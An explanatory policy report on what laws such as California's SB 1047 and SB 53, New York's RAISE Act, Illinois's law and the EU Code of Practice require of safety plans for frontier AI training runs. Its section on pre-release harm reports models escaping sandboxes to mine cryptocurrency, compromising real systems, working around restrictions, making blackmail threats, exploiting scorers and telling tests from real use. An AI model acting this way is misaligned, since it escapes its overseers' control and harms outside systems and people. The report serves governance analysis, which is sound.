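# Safety plans for training large AI models: what a law could require and how much can be fixed in advance

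## What a safety plan for a training run is

A safety plan for a training run is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets out, for one model, the risks it expects, the safeguards and tests it will use, and the conditions under which it will stop. The training run is the computation that produces the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to write down how they will manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use, and to do what they wrote. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could apparently comply by writing a thin plan and following it.

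A law could spell out what a good safety plan contains, but legislators would have to write it before anyone knows what the models it governs will be able to do.

### How developers make a large model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each one sets the strength of a connection between units in a network that loosely resembles the brain's. Engineers use an algorithm to set these numbers rather than choosing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a repeated process in which the model makes mistakes on examples and the algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance.

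The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The model predicts each next fragment of a huge amount of text, and training adjusts it slightly whenever it is wrong. Grammar, chemistry and programming all help with prediction, so the model learns some of each. Developers then usually train it on worked examples of the behaviour they want.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after that, and in it the model acts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the open-source model ROME, describes a loop with three steps. The model gets a task, such as fixing a software bug, and works on it by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. When the attempt ends, a scoring program (often just the software's own tests) gives the whole record of the attempt a single score. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely, and the updated model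 makes more attempts. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million such records, and their system can run tens of thousands of practice environments at once. People cannot build environments by hand at that rate. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has AI agents build them and uses an internal platform to check their quality.

Until about 2025, most improvement came from bigger models and more data in pretraining. Since then, the *International AI Safety Report* finds, it has come increasingly from post-training techniques, including RL, and from extra computation when the model is used. So a growing share of what a model can do comes from the part of training in which it can use a computer.

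### How harm can arise before release

Many AI companies based their first safety policies on testing a model just before release, as a car is crash-tested before sale. That timing works for cars because the danger starts when somebody drives them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that it suits AI badly, because merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger outsiders.

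The most concrete danger is that the model acts on real machines while it is still learning. Developers try to prevent this by containing the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where mistakes should do no harm. ROME got outside its sandbox. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but when it compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The model had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and diverted processors to mining, though neither was part of any task. Ordinary network security gave the team its first sign of the problem, and the training curves had shown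 nothing unusual.

Engineers know the rule that should prevent such things. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on RL, says that an agent able to take real actions must train only against copies and mock systems, because exploring includes doing things nobody anticipated. Developers don't always follow this rule. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of risks during training, reports that several open-source projects for RL on code use no sandbox, and that developers sometimes loosen access restrictions on purpose so that the model's tools will work.

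The largest companies have had failures too, though the best-documented ones come from testing and internal use and did not depend on a model's release. In July 2026 some of Anthropic's strongest models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases, in which its model Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token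 or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Training also creates a risk of theft, because a model's weights are a file and anyone who copies the file has the model. METR points out that a company can end misuse that depends on access to a model by withdrawing it from release or telling staff to stop using it, but can't undo training in the same way, because the weights can be stolen once they exist. It is hard to judge from outside how well companies guard their weights, and the assessment cited here is two years old. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders.

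Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public saw it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues list reasons why this period is risky: the newest model is usually the company's most capable, it may work with access to training systems and security controls, and some staff may use a variant without the usual safety filters. A model with that access could also corrupt the data or code used to build its successor. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. The Californian and New York laws have since begun to fill that gap.

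Last, faults that a model learns in training can stay with it. If a scoring program passes bad work, RL rewards that work, and the ROME team warns that the model then learns to exploit the scorer instead of solving the task. Pretraining can also introduce faults. Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail threats and concluded that the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says that newer models no longer do this. One company's diagnosis of its own model is modest evidence, but it suggests that such faults can outlast the stage that produced them and that developers can sometimes train them out.

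### Plan, framework and safety case

Three kinds of document appear in laws and company policies, and people often confuse them. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for severe risks across all its models. The *International AI Safety Report* counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A safety plan applies a framework to a particular model or run.

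A safety case goes further than either because it has to persuade. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It needs an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for that argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. A list of good practices the developer followed does not count unless the document explains why following them makes the outcome safe.

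Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger security for any model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The plan for this spring's training run specifies when the team will test for that ability, who will see the results, and which results would halt the run. The safety case is the argument that going ahead is acceptably safe with those tests and that security in place. It must also justify the framework's threshold by explaining why a model just below it is harmless enough.

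Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds healthcare and high-rise buildings to the list. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some engineers think they give false assurance because a sound one is very hard to write and hard to review. Most discussion of safety cases for AI has concerned the decision to release a model, but the same form of argument can inform the decision to begin or continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases for training an aspiration.

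### The compute threshold

A law also has to say which training runs it covers, and here lawmakers have mostly counted arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for pretraining:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out the correction takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 FLOP threshold that, as Belfield notes, became a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that threshold. RL adds more computation,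 most of it spent on the model's attempts at its tasks, and a law has to specify whether that computation counts.

The amount of computation is an attractive measure because a developer can work it out before the run begins. Belfield grants that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after release. Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists among its main difficulties that the threshold may fail to screen out safe models.

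### Kinds of rule

Once a law covers a training run, it can impose prescriptive rules or performance rules. A prescriptive rule requires a particular measure, such as fitting a car with lights. A performance rule requires a result, such as the driver being able to see in the dark, and leaves the method open. Both examples come from an American court in *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), which the Mercatus Center, a policy research centre, quotes for its remark that the two kinds of rule are not very different in practice. That is true for headlights, because everybody knows that lamps let drivers see, but much less true for most AI safeguards, because nobody is sure which measures produce the required result.

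A management-based rule requires a firm to plan for its own risks and then follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied such rules in food safety and other fields. A cannery, for example, has to work out where contamination could enter its product, write down how it will prevent that, and follow what it wrote. The approach suits industries where firms differ widely and regulators can hardly measure results. Its weakness, according to Coglianese and Lazer, is that nobody can say precisely what good management is. Almost all Western regulation of AI so far has been management-based, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The laws on safety plans are also management-based.

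An approval regime gives a regulator the final decision. For example, a pharmacy may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has agreed that it is safe. Approval can be combined with any of the other rules, since a regulator may check for a named measure, a result or an adequate plan. It can also come before development. Belfield suggests that governments might one day approve frontier training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

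### What could a law fix in advance?

People who ask whether anyone can specify a safety plan in advance are usually asking several questions at once, which may have different answers.

Of the things a law could fix in advance, the list of topics a plan must address takes the least foresight. Belfield would have developers submit evidence of the capabilities and risks they expect, details of their information security and their plans for testing. The training authorisation in *Certified Safe* covers most of the same topics and includes a timeline and estimates of how capabilities will progress. Containment, theft, internal use and the conditions for stopping are also obvious candidates, because problems have already occurred in these areas or plainly could. A list based on past problems will still have gaps, though. The ROME team called its model's behaviour unanticipated, and a plan written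 the week before might well have left it out.

A law could specify some tests and evidence in advance. For containment, it might require an outside team to spend two weeks trying to break out of the sandbox. Tests of the model itself are harder to specify. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Lawmakers who name a test in a statute also have to account for models they have never seen.

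Pass marks are easy to write into a law, but it is hard to find ones that are both measurable and lasting. Buhl and colleagues, in a sketch of a safety case, call a risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. A legislature could enact that number, but no existing test of a model comes near to measuring it. A maximum score on a set of questions about dangerous biology can be measured, but it is only as good as the test and may be out of date within a year or two. Even *Certified Safe*, which proposes requiring a regulator's permission before training starts, would not set the requirements for release at that point. The regulator and the developer would write them together during the run.

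## California's two attempts: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills requiring developers of frontier models to write safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The first draft of SB 1047 required developers to assess a model's dangers before training it, but the drafters gradually removed that requirement over the next six months.

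### A verdict before training

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It required a developer to decide, before training such a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes people might make to the model after training, such as giving it new tools or removing its safeguards.

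The bill defined a hazardous capability by the harm it could enable. These harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model doing on its own what would be a crime if a human did it, and anything comparably severe. The harm had to be significantly harder to cause without such a model. Capabilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring them out also counted.

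A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the bill allowed a comparison instead. A developer could clear a planned model if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test of ability) than either a model outside the bill's scope that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that had already received a positive determination. This might have helped a company well behind its rivals, but not one building the strongest model in the world, because it would have no stronger model to use for comparison.

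Developers who could not clear a model could still train it if they first took certain precautions. They had to write a protocol naming the specific tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, so each developer would have set its own pass marks before the run began. Developers also had to hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

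A coalition of industry groups called the determination a catch-22, because a developer would have to train the model to test it but could not train it until it had the result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, records this objection, but the committee thought the coalition had misread the bill. On its reading, a developer only had to determine whether it could clear the model, and could train it either way. The committee expected most developers to be unable to clear their models in advance.

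The committee was right about the text, but its answer implies that the determination would have very little effect. If almost every developer would fail to make one, the protection had to come from the precautions.

### How the drafters took it out

The drafters first weakened the determination. The 16 April version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed "shall" to "may", which made assessing a model before training optional, and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". A developer that claimed the exemption was excused from most of the bill's other duties. If it had claimed the exemption by a good-faith mistake, it still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met those duties.

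In June an Assembly committee removed the exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) calls it confusing to make developers assess a model before it exists, and quotes with approval the California Chamber of Commerce's version of the catch-22. The committee's other reason, which the Chamber would not have liked, was that exempting some models made little sense in a bill based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky. After the change, every developer of a covered model (the bill's term for a model it regulated) would have to write a protocol and assess the model's risks.

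Until August, the bill required developers to set out in their protocols, before training, the specific tests they planned to run. The amended bill required them to record specific tests before release instead. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writes that the change was made because testing can be iterative and it might not be possible to specify tests upfront.

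This is a notable concession, because Calvin's organisation was one of the bill's sponsors. The legislature had asked each developer, which knew its own plans, to write the tests for its own model rather than write them itself, and even the bill's supporters came to doubt that this was feasible. They were also bargaining for votes and the industry's consent, so the amendment was not purely a technical judgement. But Calvin's reason is technical, and it applies more strongly to a legislature, which knows less about the model than the developer does.

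### What the final bill required before training

The final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computation, if that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would update the two computation thresholds every year. Apart from adjustments for inflation, only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds.

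The cost test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. A run that just met both tests would have used 10^26 FLOP and cost $100 million, which is 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Once a dollar bought more than that, a run of just over 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law, whatever the model could do. The Assembly committee recognized this problem and noted that the legislature might have to step in.

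The committee also doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across all the fine-tuning the bill covered. The bill would have kept the original developer responsible for the model until somebody had added nearly a third as much computation as the original training. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour at 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked specification.

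Before the run started, a developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place that accounted for the model's risks and for sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy under the developer's control. When deciding whether to do so, it had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

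The developer also had to write a safety plan, called a safety and security protocol. It had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The list of critical harms was much the same as before, with mass casualties added to the items on cyberattacks and autonomous crime. The protocol also had to identify a testing procedure for that risk and describe how the procedure dealt with later modifications and with the possibility of the model helping to build another dangerous model. Finally, it had to describe when the developer would shut everything down and how the developer could change the protocol itself.

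One clause required the developer to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed them. A promise to monitor training closely would presumably have been too vague, but a promise that two named engineers would read every containment alert within an hour would have passed, whether or not reading alerts is a good way to contain a model. Because the clause left the substance of the protocol to the developer, a legislature could write it without knowing anything about future models.

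The remaining duties were meant to ensure that the developer followed the protocol. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

The developer had further duties before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so these duties covered internal deployment as well as release. It had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and record the specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not use or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill no longer included the first draft's separate ban on starting to train such a model.

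### Reasonable care

The final bill therefore combined a management-based rule, the protocol, with a very general performance rule, the duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risk. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that reasonable assurance was probably the stricter standard, but that courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care. On that view, the change probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

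Legislators have long used a standard of reasonable care to cover situations that nobody has foreseen. They require drivers to take care, for example, and a court decides afterwards whether a driver on black ice did so. SB 1047 listed factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks. The comparison with other developers would have let the standard rise as practice improved, without a new statute, but it would also have kept the standard low if every developer was doing poorly.

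Relying on courts is a weakness because they usually rule after something has gone wrong, and the harms this bill covered started at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The audits were meant to catch problems sooner. The bill required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted report. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill defined incidents broadly, to include the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

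Penalties under SB 1047 could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a run that used $100 million of computation, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. After the August amendments, the state could collect these penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, a developer that wrote a bad protocol risked a court order but no fine.

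### Objections and replies

Apart from the catch-22, the objection most relevant to safety plans was that the bill was too vague. Early drafts required developers to follow all relevant guidance, including industry best practices and the standards of unnamed bodies. The industry coalition complained that nobody yet knew what those were and wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Wiener replied that he had deliberately left the definition open because it was not yet possible to specify the right guidance in full, or even to say who would write it. The Senate committee accepted his reasoning but thought the language was still arguably too vague, since both prosecutors and developers would need concrete standards. The final bill required developers only to consider such guidance.

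The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, also criticized it, telling the Senate committee that a threshold of $500 million in damage would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. That seems right, because a test can show that a model finds a certain kind of software flaw, but the damage depends on who uses the model, which systems they attack and how quickly the defenders respond.

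Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic had objected to the Frontier Model Division, a state office planned under SB 1047 that would have issued prescriptive guidance and enforced it before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this too rigid for a technology at such an early stage. The August amendments removed the office, and Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, though it still worried that another agency had inherited the power to set binding rules for auditors.

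Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to copy, feared that they would have to build a kill switch into every copy and be held responsible for whatever others did with it. The Assembly committee addressed the first concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. Later amendments partly addressed the second by counting a harm as critical only if the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it.

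Other opponents, such as the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, denied that there was anything to regulate, and the group called the dangers "speculative fiction". The Senate committee pointed out that industry leaders had publicly described extinction from AI as a risk, and that seven large companies had already promised the White House similar safeguards. The second point is stronger because it suggests that companies could carry out the duties, whatever anyone thought of the risk.

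### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it put stringent standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk environment or handled sensitive data. He argued that any such law should be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and should keep pace with them.

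Newsom's complaint about scope has some merit. The Assembly committee had acknowledged that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day cause critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might prove harmless. But the complaint is hard to reconcile with his later signing of SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

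The complaint about use makes sense for a law on products, but it is hard to satisfy in a law that applies before training, because a general-purpose model has no particular use at that stage. On the stringent standards, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. The main exception was reasonable care, which would have let a court find a policy inadequate. SB 53 kept the other three requirements and dropped reasonable care.

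### What SB 53 requires

Nine months after the veto, a group of experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and RL as well as the original run, so 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL bring a model into scope. A company counts as a frontier developer from the moment it starts a run that it intends to take that far. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and must write, publish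 and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten things:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
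5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

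SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

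Most of the topics on SB 53's list would belong in a safety plan for a training run, but some important ones are missing. SB 1047 would have required developers to describe when they would shut a model down, and SB 53 does not. SB 53 also does not mention containment during training, though a careful developer might cover it because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development. None of the law's duties has to be met before training starts. Developers are due to review safeguards at release and at extensive internal use, when the riskiest part of RL may already be over.

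The Act does more about internal use. Besides covering it in the framework, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Quarterly reporting is slow by the industry's standards. A model like Mythos Preview, which was used only internally for six weeks, can complete that whole period between two summaries.

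Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a Californian company's model mined cryptocurrency during training without hurting anyone, as ROME did, the company would have to report it only if the behaviour fitted the clause on deception.

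### Promises without a pass mark

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or when it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, and the leading developers' revenue is many times higher.

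The duty to comply turns a voluntary policy into a legal obligation, but the company decides what that obligation contains. For the second item on the list, one developer could set its biological threshold at a model that saves a trained virologist a month of work, while another could set it at a model that designs a new pathogen with no human help. Both would have defined a threshold, and nothing in the Act makes the second developer's choice unlawful. The Act also does not require any test, or any result that a model must achieve before training continues.

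A company can also change its promises. If it materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 does not forbid weakening the framework or let anyone reject the justification. A company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for making a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise vagueness. SB 1047 would have discouraged this by requiring terms that an outsider could check, but SB 53 has no similar clause.

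The defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce information first. Companies must publish a report on each new frontier model, and large companies must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The Act protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations. Anyone can now compare companies' frameworks and see when a company lowers its standards. The legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in the Act's findings, where it described the Act's purpose as transparency and left safety to depend partly on developers taking due care.

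### The first year

Critics questioned whether SB 53 went far enough almost as soon as it took effect. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), published in January, scored the law against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the Act foundational but limited. The result partly reflects the choice of principles, because a law designed to require disclosure will score poorly against principles that require safety.

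The fullest assessment of the law so far is *Trust but Verify*, a November report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while developers, who have most of the expertise, manage the risks. They note that some of those risks materialized during the Act's first year, when models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

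Singer and colleagues, who were helping to guide the Act's implementation, call it a critical first step but say much remains to be done. They say California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. It must also make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which is a reasonable worry given how few events count as incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Ten months after the Act came into force, they still treated some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

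One of the team's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their closeness to the subject gives their practical advice some weight, but it also makes them unlikely to conclude that the whole approach is mistaken.

Outsiders will find it hard to check such conclusions for a while. The public can read the frameworks, but incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027. That year, the state's Department of Technology must also start recommending annually whether to update the Act's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. The legislature would have to make any change, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency do so by regulation.

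### New York and Illinois

Other states have copied California's design. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national framework. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and later revised it. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the act's distinctive feature is an oversight office alongside incident reporting. An earlier version also required independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

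Illinois restored the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law otherwise closely mirrors California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

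The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to the rules on selling shares, which require a company to disclose its risks without the state judging the shares' quality. The comparison describes the law's method well, but an investor who reads a prospectus and buys anyway mostly risks his own money, while a catastrophic AI failure could hurt people who have never used the model or heard of the company.

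Illinois's audits do not change this, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to check compliance with the bill's requirements, including reasonable care. An Illinois auditor can verify a promise to test for biological capabilities every month of a training run, but will have very little to verify if the company has promised only to test as appropriate.

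## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act also relies on developers' own safety plans, but it applies earlier in a model's development than California's SB 53 and gives a regulator more say over the plans. A developer has to tell the European Commission, the Union's executive, about a large model as soon as it knows how big the training run will be. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission as a guide to meeting the Act's duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers most of what a safety plan for a training run would need.

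### Duties that start with the run

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 exceeded this threshold, which is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no such risk, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

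Under the notification rule in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to give notice from the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. Developers usually know before the model meets it. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the news site PPC Land, they reserve computing power for a large run well ahead, so they can predict before training starts that they will pass the threshold. Even the day the model meets the threshold comes early in a large run, since a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 2% of its computation.

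According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main pretraining run, and the duties apply from then on. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (including those from development), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Computation used to generate artificial training data counts towards the threshold, even if the developer later discards the data, but computation used for failed experiments does not.

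These duties apply to companies that place a model on the Union's market. The Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others. A company that kept a model only for its own research might not be subject to the duties.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already becoming outdated. The experts who led the chapter's drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The European Commission now lists the threshold as under review.

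### The framework and the trigger points

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The first is to write a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, who is responsible for what, and how it will update the framework. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and the assumptions behind that estimate.

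The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A company that settles its computing budget on 1 March, for example, must notify the Commission by 15 March and finish the framework by 12 April. If it starts pretraining on 20 March, it can train for about three weeks without a framework. This gap mainly affects newcomers, because established developers will already have a framework. The company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of finishing the framework.

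During training, the developer runs light tests, often automated, at "trigger points" that it defines in the framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of computation, a stage of development or the moment the model gets a new tool. The developer must also carry out a full assessment before release and repeat it whenever something seriously undermines the last one. The Code's standards of scientific rigour apply to the full assessment but not to the light tests.

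### Four risks, and tiers for each

Every developer has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The first three resemble SB 53's list, and the fourth has no counterpart there. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, so the Code can still cover a danger that its drafters missed.

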